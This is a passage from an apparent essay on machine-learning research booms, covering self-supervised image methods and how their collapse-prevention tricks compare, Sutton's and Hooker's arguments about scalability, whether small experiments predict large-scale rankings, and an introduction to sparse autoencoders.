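where *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the outputs for the two views, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the predictor's guesses, and *D* is the negative of their similarity. "Stop" is the stop-gradient, which treats its contents as a fixed target when the program works out how to change the weights.

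SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy after 100 epochs. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its lowest possible value and accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Removing the predictor also gave 0.1%. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales values within a batch, from the small networks after the main one lowered accuracy to 34.6%, but the outputs didn't collapse. Batches of 256 to 2,048 images all gave between 67.0% and 68.1%.

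At about the same time, BYOL's inventors found that their method could also work without the momentum encoder if they raised the predictor's learning rate tenfold. With that change, it scored 66.9% after 300 epochs. It had earlier failed without the encoder because the learning rate was unsuitable.

Explaining why SimSiam works took longer. Chen and He suggest that it alternates between improving the encoder and improving a hidden target for each image. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers a different account, in which the predictor and the stop-gradient together push the outputs away from their common centre. Both explanations came after the discovery, and researchers could use SimSiam without them.

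### Decorrelation and self-distillation

Two methods from 2021 prevent collapse with an explicit rule about the outputs. Barlow Twins minimises

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − *C*<sub>*ii*</sub>)² + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *C*<sub>*ij*</sub>²,

where *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the correlation, over a batch, between the *i*th output number for one view and the *j*th for the other. The first term makes each number agree across views, and the second makes different numbers carry different information. A constant output doesn't vary, so it can't satisfy the first term. VICReg uses three separate terms. One makes the views agree, one keeps every number varying from image to image, and one removes correlations between the numbers.

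DINO, also from 2021, uses self-distillation. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher, which is a momentum encoder of the student. The student sees small crops as well as large ones, so it has to infer the whole image from a part. To prevent collapse, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's output and sharpens the result. It worked especially well with Transformers. According to the survey *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), DINO beat other methods on a small Transformer by 3.5% with a linear probe and by 7.9% with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

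### How far apart the methods were

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers proposed more than a hundred such methods within two years, claiming the best ImageNet result for each, and that most improved on the last by about one point. Ozbulak and colleagues downloaded the ResNet-50 encoders that twelve teams had released and trained a linear classifier on each. They then tested the classifiers on the usual ImageNet images, a newly collected set called ImageNet v2, and sketches of the same objects. The table gives results for eight of the twelve.

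| Method | What prevents collapse | ImageNet | v2 | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Negatives from the batch | 67.5 | 52.8 | 15.2 |
| SimSiam | Predictor and stop-gradient | 67.8 | 54.3 | 18.4 |
| BYOL | Predictor and momentum encoder | 73.1 | 59.7 | 21.4 |
| Barlow Twins | Decorrelated outputs | 73.2 | 59.6 | 21.6 |
| VICReg | Variance and covariance terms | 73.2 | 59.8 | 21.1 |
| MoCo | Negatives and momentum encoder | 74.4 | 61.1 | 26.1 |
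| SwAV | Balanced clusters of images | 75.0 | 61.3 | 19.3 |
| DINO | Centred and sharpened teacher | 75.1 | 61.4 | 19.2 |

These encoders didn't all train for the same length of time. SimSiam's score is close to the 68.1% that Chen and He reported after 100 epochs, so its weights probably come from a short run. VICReg's score matches what it achieves after 1,000 epochs, so the gap between the two doesn't show that VICReg is better. DINO and SwAV both train on extra small crops, which may account for some of their lead.

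Ozbulak and colleagues emphasize changes in rank, but some of those changes are noise. Barlow Twins falls from fourth place on ImageNet to seventh on ImageNet v2, but only 0.2 points, or 20 of 10,000 images, separate fourth from seventh there. The results on sketches are much stronger evidence that rankings change. MoCo leads DINO by nearly seven points on sketches, although DINO is slightly ahead on ImageNet. A lead of a point or less on ImageNet was therefore a poor guide to which encoder would do better on unfamiliar images.

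Other tests of frozen encoders also found small gaps. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that, with a ResNet-50, the share of pixels in indoor photographs given roughly the right depth was 62.9% for MoCo v2, 61.9% for SwAV and 61.6% for DINO. In *VISReg* (2026), MoCo v3, which is contrastive, averaged 69.5% over six datasets that included galaxies, aerial photographs and chest X-rays. DINO and iBOT, which use self-distillation, each averaged 69.6% with the same mid-sized Transformer.

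Self-supervised methods still aren't interchangeable in every new setting. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), DINO scored about 37 on one dataset where SimCLR scored 72 and BYOL 70. In *Kernel VICReg for Self-Supervised Learning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (2025), which compares methods on a small ResNet-18, VICReg scored between SimCLR and BYOL on one dataset and collapsed on another. Failures this large may come from unsuitable hyperparameters, but someone who lacks the resources to tune a method will still be stuck with the poor results.

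### Two losses that are nearly the same

Contrastive losses push the representations of different images apart, while Barlow Twins and VICReg reduce the correlation between the dimensions of the representation. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* that simplified versions of the two approaches are almost the same.

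Put the outputs for a batch in a table *K* with one column per image and one row per output number. The contrastive loss, *L*<sub>c</sub>, multiplies every column by every other column (as a scalar product), squares the results and adds them up. It is zero when no two images have overlapping outputs. The non-contrastive loss, *L*<sub>nc</sub>, does the same with the rows. The theorem relates them by

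*L*<sub>nc</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> ‖row *j*‖⁴ = *L*<sub>c</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖column *i*‖⁴.

For example, take a matrix whose columns are the outputs for three images, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The products between pairs of images are 1, 0 and 1. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so *L*<sub>c</sub> is 4. The two rows are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and their product is 1, so *L*<sub>nc</sub> is 2. The fourth powers of the lengths add up to 8 for the rows and 6 for the columns, and 2 + 8 = 4 + 6.

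The short proof uses two sums that are always equal. The first adds up the squared dot products of all pairs of columns, including each column with itself, and the second does the same for rows. The dot product of a column or row with itself is its squared length, so these terms contribute the fourth powers of the lengths. The remaining terms in each sum make up one of the two losses.

If every column has length 1 and all the rows have equal length, the sums of fourth powers are constants, so lowering one loss lowers the other by the same amount. Real methods usually fix the lengths of only the rows or only the columns, and Garrido and colleagues show that this limits how far the two losses can differ. SimCLR doesn't fit the theorem because its loss uses plain similarities instead of squares. A version with absolute values does fit, and it scored 68.7%, compared with 68.6% for the original.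 BYOL and SimSiam have neither kind of term in their losses, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### What tuning did for SimCLR

The published results after 100 epochs were 64.7% for SimCLR and 68.6% for VICReg, a larger gap than we would expect if their losses are so similar.

Garrido and colleagues changed VICReg into SimCLR one step at a time. VICReg reached 68.13% accuracy. Replacing its sum of squares with an exponential form like InfoNCE's gave 68.00%, and then comparing images instead of output numbers gave 67.92%. The remaining changes, which led to SimCLR with its original settings, lowered accuracy to 66.33%. Most of the loss therefore came after the switch to comparing images, which was supposed to be what separated the two families of methods.

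The team then gave SimCLR the same projection head as VICReg and tuned it heavily. With a temperature of 0.15 and a new learning rate, SimCLR reached 68.6%. They also fixed a bug in popular versions of the SimCLR code that divided some gradients by the number of processors, and the fix had a significant effect. Anyone who had used that code as a baseline would have underestimated SimCLR, much as metric-learning researchers underestimated the contrastive loss by copying old scores.

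After 1,000 epochs, a tuned variant of SimCLR scored 72.6%, up from SimCLR's original 69.3%, while VICReg scored 73.3%. Garrido and colleagues think more tuning would close the gap, but tuning with runs that long would have taken too much compute. Tuning also raised VICReg's accuracy with only 256 output dimensions from a published 55.9% to 61.4%, and a larger head raised it further to 65.0%. VICReg's supposed need for very wide outputs was therefore partly due to its settings.

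Two members of this team, Adrien Bardes and Yann LeCun, had helped invent VICReg, so they had little reason to exaggerate how well SimCLR could perform. This makes the result more convincing than a typical retest by a rival.

### What people still use

Some of the most widely used descendants of these methods replace one of the views with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses InfoNCE to train an image encoder and a text encoder so that each image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. The caption already describes what the image means, so nobody has to choose crops or colour changes that preserve that meaning. A user can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

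Google's SigLIP (2023) simplified the loss. It treats every combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question, with the loss

−log *σ*(*y*(*ts* + *b*)),

where *σ* converts a score to a probability, *s* is the similarity, *y* is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and *t* and *b* are learned. In 2020, Chen and colleagues had tested a similar loss in SimCLR and found it much worse than InfoNCE, at 51.6% against 63.9%. SigLIP's version adds the offset *b*, which starts out strongly negative because almost all the combinations are false. As with the relativistic loss for GANs, a fair-looking comparison had rejected an idea that later worked in a different setting with a small addition. SigLIP 2 (2025) also includes self-distillation, so it combines two branches of the boom.

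Developers train many text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for search, in much the same way as CLIP. The positive pair is a question and a passage that answers it, and other passages serve as negatives.

The DINO line uses images alone. DINOv2 (2023) combined DINO's loss with one from iBOT, which hides patches of the image and asks the student to predict the teacher's output for them. DINOv3 (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters. People use these encoders for tasks far from ImageNet, such as detecting defects in manufactured objects, the purpose of the system described in *ReFP-AD* (2026). Replacing that system's DINOv2 encoder with the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 lowered its score for spotting faulty items from 98.6% to 98.2% on one dataset and from 97.3% to 96.8% on another, so the newest encoder isn't always the best choice.

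Other researchers use these encoders to train image generators, by making a generator's internal representations resemble the encoder's. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) reports an FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, of 11.0 with MoCo v3, 10.6 with CLIP, 9.6 with DINOv2 and 9.4 with DINOv3. These encoders differ in size and training data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the training method. In a similar experiment, *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that DINOv2 gave better linear-probe accuracy than CLIP (68.4% against 62.5%) but a slightly worse FID (4.67 against 4.42).

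### Whether the remaining tricks can go

DINO and its successors still rely on a teacher, a stop-gradient and carefully chosen schedules. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares the usual ways of preventing collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole and claims that all these tricks can be removed.

LeJEPA's loss has two terms, balanced by one setting. The first makes the outputs for different views agree. The second, called SIGReg, makes the outputs over a batch follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. To limit computation, SIGReg projects the outputs onto random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a bell curve. Collapsed outputs sit at a single point, so they fail the test in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, for a fixed total spread, this shape minimises certain errors when the representation's eventual task is unknown.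 They report 79% on ImageNet with ViT-H/14, a very large Transformer.

That score is weak evidence of how LeJEPA compares with DINO at the same size. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It evaluates encoders from Open-Knowledge-AI's *ImageNet-1K Self-Supervised ViT Baselines*, all trained on the same images with one code base and one training strategy. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for a small and a mid-sized Transformer.

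| Network and training | LeJEPA | DINO | iBOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 100 epochs | 62.5 | 70.0 | 70.9 |
| Small, 300 epochs | 66.4 | 73.8 | 75.2 |
| Mid-sized, 100 epochs | 69.7 | 73.9 | 77.0 |
| Mid-sized, 300 epochs | 72.4 | 75.2 | 78.6 |

LeJEPA trails in every row, by 3 to 9 points. Demirel and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they hadn't trained these encoders themselves. A shared training strategy could suit DINO better than LeJEPA, but LeJEPA's main attraction is that it needs little tuning, so it should do well without a strategy tailored to it. The gap is smaller for the larger network, so it might shrink further at even larger sizes, which nobody has compared in this way.

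Demirel and colleagues also offer an explanation. LeJEPA applies its rule to the output of the projection head, but users discard the head and keep the representation that feeds into it. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first equally often −1, 0 or 1 and the second always 0. A head that outputs the first number and its absolute value produces two uncorrelated numbers that both vary, although only the first number in the representation varies. The team added an extra part, a penalty on the representation itself, to six methods, including SimCLR, BYOL, DINO and LeJEPA, and nearest-neighbour accuracy improved for all six on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

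Claims about LeJEPA's stability have held up fairly well, with exceptions. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that 3 of 36 runs with SIGReg's default weight collapsed unless gradient clipping limited the size of each update. In a short training run from scratch in *Le MuMo JEPA* (2026), LeJEPA beat a method modelled on DINOv3, though not the official DINOv3 recipe. Someone with little time to tune may still be right to choose a simple method whose best results are a few points worse.

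Similar simplifications have reached image-text training. *LeVLJEPA ViT B DataComp 200k* reports, from its own measurements, that its encoder performs about as well as contrastive ones in probes of whole images and better than CLIP and SigLIP at labelling regions within an image.

### Why this boom converged

A shared benchmark can't be the whole explanation, because architecture search had CIFAR-10 and its methods still failed to beat random choice. The ImageNet probe didn't make testing especially fast either. Fitting the linear classifier takes little compute, but each of Garrido and colleagues' 100-epoch training runs took about a day on eight GPUs. Released weights helped more, letting Ozbulak and colleagues compare twelve methods without retraining any encoders.

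Collapse probably mattered most, because it made ablation results very clear. Luck or tuning could not plausibly hide a drop in accuracy from 67.7% to 0.1%. Such a result can still mislead, as BYOL's failure without its momentum encoder did, but a single run that works without a part proves that the part isn't essential. Researchers could therefore quickly settle which parts a method needed. Questions about differences of one or two points of accuracy took much longer, and Garrido and colleagues needed a theorem, a bug fix and a lot of tuning to answer one.

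Researchers also had an incentive to remove components, because they could publish the simpler version as a new method. SimSiam is roughly BYOL without the momentum encoder, and Chen and He could present it as a discovery, not just as a criticism of BYOL. In the capsule boom, a network without routing was only a baseline, so the people who built one had less to gain.

People outside the field then tested these methods on problems the inventors hadn't tuned for. *scSSL-Bench* (2025) compared them on single-cell data. *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (2026) compared five ways of training the same Transformer on videos of operations, including MoCo v3 and a masked autoencoder. SimDINOv2, a simplified relative of DINOv2, did best on most tasks. The paper used default settings for several of the other methods, so the comparison isn't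 entirely equal, but a team building surgical software has no stake in which laboratory's method wins.

### Whether fewer groups would have been enough

The core recipe came from very few organizations. Of the eight methods in the table of released encoders, six came from Facebook's researchers, often with university partners, and two from Google and DeepMind. The same people also worked on several of the methods. LeCun, for example, helped invent both Barlow Twins and VICReg, so those two aren't independent discoveries of decorrelation.

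Researchers at Facebook and DeepMind separately found, within months of each other, that a network could learn without negatives or a momentum encoder. Either group would probably have found this without the other, although Facebook's Chen and He were building on DeepMind's BYOL and might not have looked without it. A handful of well-funded teams might well have arrived at the same recipe at about the same time, even if none of the other hundred or so methods had existed.

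Two facts count against cutting the field down that far. SimCLR's parts came from many earlier papers, and the idea of making representations agree across views goes back at least to 1992, so the small groups relied on many other researchers' work. iBOT, whose masked-patch loss became half of DINOv2, came from ByteDance and several universities, and someone choosing which teams to fund in 2020 would have had no obvious reason to include that group.

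## Whether scalability predicts which methods last

A funder in 2020 who couldn't tell which teams to back could still have asked which methods would gain most from faster computers. Much of the field takes that question from a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning.

### Cheap computation and built-in knowledge

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that search and learning, general methods that can use ever more computation, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. But computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, methods that can use the extra computing power overtake those that can't.

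Most of Sutton's examples come from older AI. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern appeared in Go about twenty years later, with a program that combined search with learning from games it played against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but says that progress then levels off.

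If he is right, booms are likely to form around the wrong methods. A boom usually starts when a new method quickly beats the previous best result, and built-in knowledge often produces quick improvements.

Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had the main algorithms by 1989, but most of the field didn't take deep networks seriously until the 2010s. Ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, but they were poor at doing many calculations at once, as a neural network's large matrix multiplications require. Graphics processors, built for video games, happened to be good at such parallel work. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise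 cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two such cores and four graphics processors.

Sutton and Hooker agree that today's benchmark scores are a poor guide to which ideas will succeed, and that the cost of computation has a large influence. They disagree about whether the methods that succeed are better. Sutton treats computation as a single resource that gets cheaper for everyone, so a method that uses it well really is better in the long run. Hooker argues that only some calculations get cheaper. Computer Architecture Today, a blog on chip design, describes current chips as exceptionally good at matrix multiplication and calls an idea that needs something else "at best a high-risk long shot". A method may therefore look scalable only because engineers built the chips for its predecessors.

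The history of deep networks supports Hooker on this point, since thirty years of faster ordinary processors had not been enough to make them succeed. It also supports Sutton, because a general learning method did beat hand-built ones once the right chips existed.

### A test for young methods

Sutton doesn't offer a test, but his argument and Hooker's suggest three questions to ask about a method early in its boom:

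- Does performance keep rising with more computation and data?
- Does the method run mostly as large matrix multiplications?
- Can people use it on a new task without designing parts by hand or collecting labels?

The table answers them for the four booms, using only what researchers knew about two years after each boom began.

| Boom, and date of judgement | Keeps improving? | Matrix operations? | Free of hand design and labels? |
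|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, late 2018 | Doubtful | Yes | No, people design the options and the scores need labels |
| GANs, mid-2016 | Unknown | Yes | Mostly, but training needs delicate tuning |
| Capsule networks, late 2019 | No | Only awkwardly | No, needs labels |
| Contrastive learning, mid-2020 | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but people choose the image alterations |

Contrastive learning and capsule networks are the easy cases. By early 2020, the SimCLR team had shown that a much wider network learned much better representations. By July 2019, Paik and colleagues had shown that extra rounds of routing, which take more computation, made capsule networks less accurate. Barham and Isard had also reported that capsules ran badly on accelerators. Sutton doesn't mention capsules in his essay, but his warning against building in simple ideas about space and objects fits them closely, because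 they were built around a theory of how objects relate to their parts.

The need for labels shouldn't count too heavily against a method, since image classifiers such as ResNet needed them and ResNet lasted. The question about hand design is also open to interpretation. Contrastive learning relies on human knowledge about images, such as that a dog is still a dog after the picture is cropped or its colours are changed. It gets a "mostly" because the same few alterations work on most photographs, but a stricter judge could have written "no".

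### Search over hand-made options

Architecture search is harder to classify. Search is one of Sutton's two general methods, and Zoph and Le used roughly 20,000 GPU-days on it, so in 2017 their work could have seemed a good example of his argument. But the algorithm could choose only among options that people had designed, and random choices among similar options later did nearly as well. An admirer of Sutton's essay could have explained either outcome, by crediting search if the method had replaced human designers, or by counting it as another failure of built-in knowledge when it mostly didn't.

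The question about rising performance is less flexible, and the published figures already gave reason for doubt in 2018. Zoph and Le's search had reached an error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10. ENAS reported 2.89% after a search that took half a GPU-day, about 40,000 times less computation than Zoph and Le's. The options and training procedures had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search computation. Still, the error fell even though the search used far less computation, so the extra computation probably wasn't what made the earlier results good.

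A defender could have replied that ENAS used each GPU-day better by sharing weights. Researchers could settle this with the computers of the time by running the same search for ten times as long and checking whether its final networks improved.

### GANs scaled and still lost

In mid-2016, nobody could have known whether GANs would keep improving with size. Training was unstable, and the standard measure of image quality, FID, didn't appear until the following year. BigGAN showed in 2018 that much larger networks did produce better results, but diffusion models overtook GANs three years later.

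The test couldn't have predicted this, because diffusion models get the same answers as GANs. Both consist of ordinary neural networks, need no labels, and improve with size. The important difference was how reliably they scaled. A diffusion model has a fixed training target, whereas enlarging a GAN can upset the balance between its two networks. Someone might have guessed that a fixed target would make scaling easier, but researchers found out by enlarging both.

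Diffusion also fits Sutton's argument in a way that GANs don't, because it can use more computation on each image. This helped it win the benchmark but made generation slow, so developers then worked to speed it up, partly by bringing back the adversarial loss.

### When the best method changes with size

Only one of the three questions, the one about rising performance, has a numerical answer. In its first two years, a method has often been tried only at small sizes, and the test then depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

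In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared the ordinary Transformer with about ten other designs, at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same text and then on language tasks. The table shows scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language understanding tests. Each column heading gives the size of the ordinary Transformer. The Evolved Transformer came from an architecture search, the gated version uses functions from the same family as SwiGLU, and the Performer replaces full attention with an approximation that takes less compute.

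| Design | Tiny (16M) | Small (60M) | Base (223M) | Large (738M) | XL (2.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Gated Transformer | 57.0 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Performer | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | – |

The Evolved Transformer is slightly ahead of the ordinary Transformer at small sizes but 3.2 points behind at the largest, even though its largest version used about 12% more computation per example. Architecture search algorithms usually score small models because large ones take too much computation, so they may pick designs that are good only when small. But the evidence for a reversal is weaker than Tay and colleagues suggest. The leads at small sizes are only 0.2 and 0.9 points, and on a question-answering test the Evolved Transformer was behind even at the smallest size.

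Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each design's results to measure how quickly it improved with computation. For text prediction, the ordinary Transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, followed by the gated version at 0.49, the Performer at 0.25 and the Switch Transformer at 0.23. The Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, which means each piece of text passes through only a few of the network's many parts.

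Anyone who had used those slopes to pick winners would have been right to keep the ordinary Transformer but wrong to reject the Switch design. Large language models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixtures of experts, and gated functions are now standard too. Tay and colleagues had warned that they scaled up the biggest Switch model poorly, so its slope partly reflected how they had enlarged it. The gated Transformer fell four points behind at the Large size but had the best score in the table at XL, which looks more like noise from one bad run than a property of the design.

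### Small models need more tuning

Newer work suggests that many failed predictions come from careless small experiments. To find out how much tuning it takes before results follow a smooth curve as models grow, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, using many random combinations of settings at each size. With 4 combinations per size, no curve was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. The curve became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

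Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four tries, the chance of finding at least one combination that good is 1 − 0.921<sup>4</sup>, or 28%, for the small model and 73% for the large one. Being 95% sure of finding one would take 37 tries for the small model and 10 for the large one. If a boom paper compares two small models after a few tries each, the difference between them may therefore be due to luck, in which case there would be no reason to expect the ranking to hold at larger sizes.

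Good tuning still doesn't make it safe to extend the curve very far. The usual formula for the loss is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*p*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*d*<sup>*b*</sup>,

where *p* is the number of parameters, *d* is the amount of data, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Suppose there is plenty of data, so that the last term is negligible. With *p* in millions, method X has a loss of 2.0 + 10/√*p*, and method Y has a loss of 1.9 + 12/√*p*. At 100 million parameters X is ahead, with 3.0 against 3.1. They draw level at 400 million, and at 10 billion Y is ahead, with 2.02 against 2.10. But if Y's floor is really 2.0, it never catches up. Experiments on small models say very little about the floor, because their losses are still far above it.

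Lourie and colleagues met this problem when they revisited an old dispute about normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a Transformer. The original design put these layers after each block's main calculation, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting them before it. The team trained hundreds of small versions of both designs, the largest with 134 million parameters. By their own conversion rates, this took about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model.

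Normalising first scaled better across the sizes the team tried. The fitted curves implied that the older design would eventually overtake it if each curve had its own floor, but never if they shared one. The team recommended normalising first partly because the older design was harder to tune at every size. This is decent evidence that cheap experiments could have settled the question sooner, but a correct prediction about an open question would be more convincing, because the team knew the accepted answer before it began.

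### Which rankings hold

Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to changes in the model, because changing the training data breaks the link between a model's loss and its abilities. Yet some rankings of training data do hold across model sizes. *DataDecide* (2025) reports that eight ways of fitting curves across several sizes ranked sets of training data no more efficiently than experiments at a single small size did, which suggests that the rankings seldom change with size.

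Other choices about data reverse with a fairly small increase in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to repeat a limited set of text during training. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 was better by 0.139 nats, or about 15% in perplexity. The best repetition count, like the best learning rate, can depend on the model's size, whereas cleaner text probably helps models of any size.

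Rankings seem to be least stable across model sizes when methods perform similarly. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared ways of refining a language model after its main training, and found that rankings at 3 billion parameters or fewer didn't predict those at 7 billion. It recommends training small models to imitate worked answers. At 7 billion parameters, the best method was SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. But the choice of loss function made a difference of only about one percentage point, compared with about fifty for model size. One method's score at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of two points across two seeds, so some of the changes in ranking may just be noise.

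Optimizers are a similar case. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, Muon led when models were trained on a modest amount of text for their size, but two other optimizers overtook it at eight times that amount or more. Rankings could even reverse within a training run as the learning rate fell. The study also found that the fastest optimizers lost most of their advantage in larger models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes this, claiming that the gains persist if researchers adjust the settings properly as models grow. Wen's team extrapolated the settings for its largest models from smaller ones, so imperfect settings could explain the lost advantage. But if Lourie's team is right that larger models are less sensitive to their settings, this shouldn't have made much difference.

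A large gap between small models is more informative. The Performer trailed the ordinary Transformer by eight points at 16 million parameters and never caught up. Small experiments can therefore rule out some weak designs, but they are much less useful for choosing between good ones.

### Sutton and his readers on language models

People have applied the same argument in different ways to language models, the largest boom. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel pointed out that many people had used the essay to justify scaling these models up. They see language models as the only known way to turn enormous amounts of computation into learning about the world.

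Sutton was less sure that language models are an example of his lesson. They use massive computation, he said, but they also draw on a lot of human knowledge because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and he remarked that the field is "subject to bandwagons and fashions".

Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience, and noted that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning than like learning how the physical world behaves. He agreed that researchers could start from human knowledge and add the scalable part later, but said this had always turned out badly in practice. He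 speculated that people get locked into the approach they started with.

They disagreed about whether text written by people counts as built-in knowledge or as data. The essay doesn't settle this question, which determines whether the most successful method of the decade confirms the lesson or is one that the lesson implies will be surpassed. CLIP raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it descends from methods meant to do without human labels but learns from captions that people wrote. The early test partly avoids the problem because it covers only labels made for each task, which CLIP doesn't need, though knowing that CLIP succeeded may have influenced that wording.

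Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson was an observation about seventy years of history and need not apply to the next seventy.

### Prediction and hindsight

The test ranks contrastive learning first and capsule networks last, with GANs and architecture search in between, which is roughly how the booms turned out. This is limited evidence for the test, because a random ranking of four methods would match the outcome once in 24 tries, and the questions come from essays written in 2019 and 2020, when two of the four outcomes were already fairly clear. Several answers in the table are also matters of judgement.

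The essay also takes all its examples from fields in which a general method won. Sutton doesn't count the general methods that used plenty of computation and failed, so readers can't tell how often such methods succeed. He is also vague about how long they take to win. Go took twenty years longer than chess, and a boom is usually over in five years.

The test would also have rejected some great successes, including deep networks, which now dominate the field. Researchers had the main algorithms for them by 1989, but in 1991 nobody could train many layers on ordinary processors, so there was no sign that performance would keep rising. Hooker's argument suggests that if a method fails because existing machines run it badly, somebody should try it again when the machines change. It also suggests that better machines are unlikely to help a method that gets worse when given more of its own computation,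 as capsule routing did on small images.

The question about rising performance is the part most worth keeping. In two of the four booms, researchers could answer it clearly within two years, and the answer was right both times. For architecture search, it gave them reason to be suspicious a few months before the random baselines appeared. For GANs, the answer came too late and didn't help anyone foresee diffusion. The question is also useful only if researchers choose the sizes, the baseline and the amount of tuning before they see the results, because otherwise they can easily call whatever won "scalable".

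## Sparse autoencoders measured by the same tests

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would have done well on the three questions about scalability. Larger ones reconstruct a language model's activations more accurately, they run mostly as matrix multiplications, and training them requires no labeled data. Within about a year, researchers went from using them on tiny models to using them on some of the largest in use. But a more accurate reconstruction doesn't necessarily give a truer or more useful picture of the model, and most of the later disputes are about how to tell whether it does.

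### How an SAE splits activations into features

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called its activations, as the model processes text. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers want to know what each one represents, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents far more features than there are numbers in the list. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the directions can overlap because only a few features are active at once.

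An SAE tries to find those directions. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths,

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),

where *f* sets negative values to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to minimise

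*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*z*<sub>*j*</sub>|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose *x* is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild *x* exactly by giving the first two directions strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7*λ*. It could also give the third direction a strength of 5 and leave the others at zero, for a penalty of 5*λ*, so the penalty favours the single feature. The penalty also shrinks that feature slightly. With *λ* = 1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.5, because the reduction in penalty outweighs the small error.

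This loss rewards a dictionary for rebuilding activations from a few features at a time, but it doesn't measure whether those features mean anything. Researchers hope that such a dictionary will contain the concepts the model uses, and they usually check by reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

### From small models to GPT-4

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) traces the boom in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to two 2023 papers that found features in small models for things such as DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024 Anthropic scaled SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI scaled them to GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so people could study features without paying to train their own.

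Many of the variants changed how an SAE limits the number of active features:

- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input, which avoids the shrinking.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so complicated inputs can use more features than simple ones.
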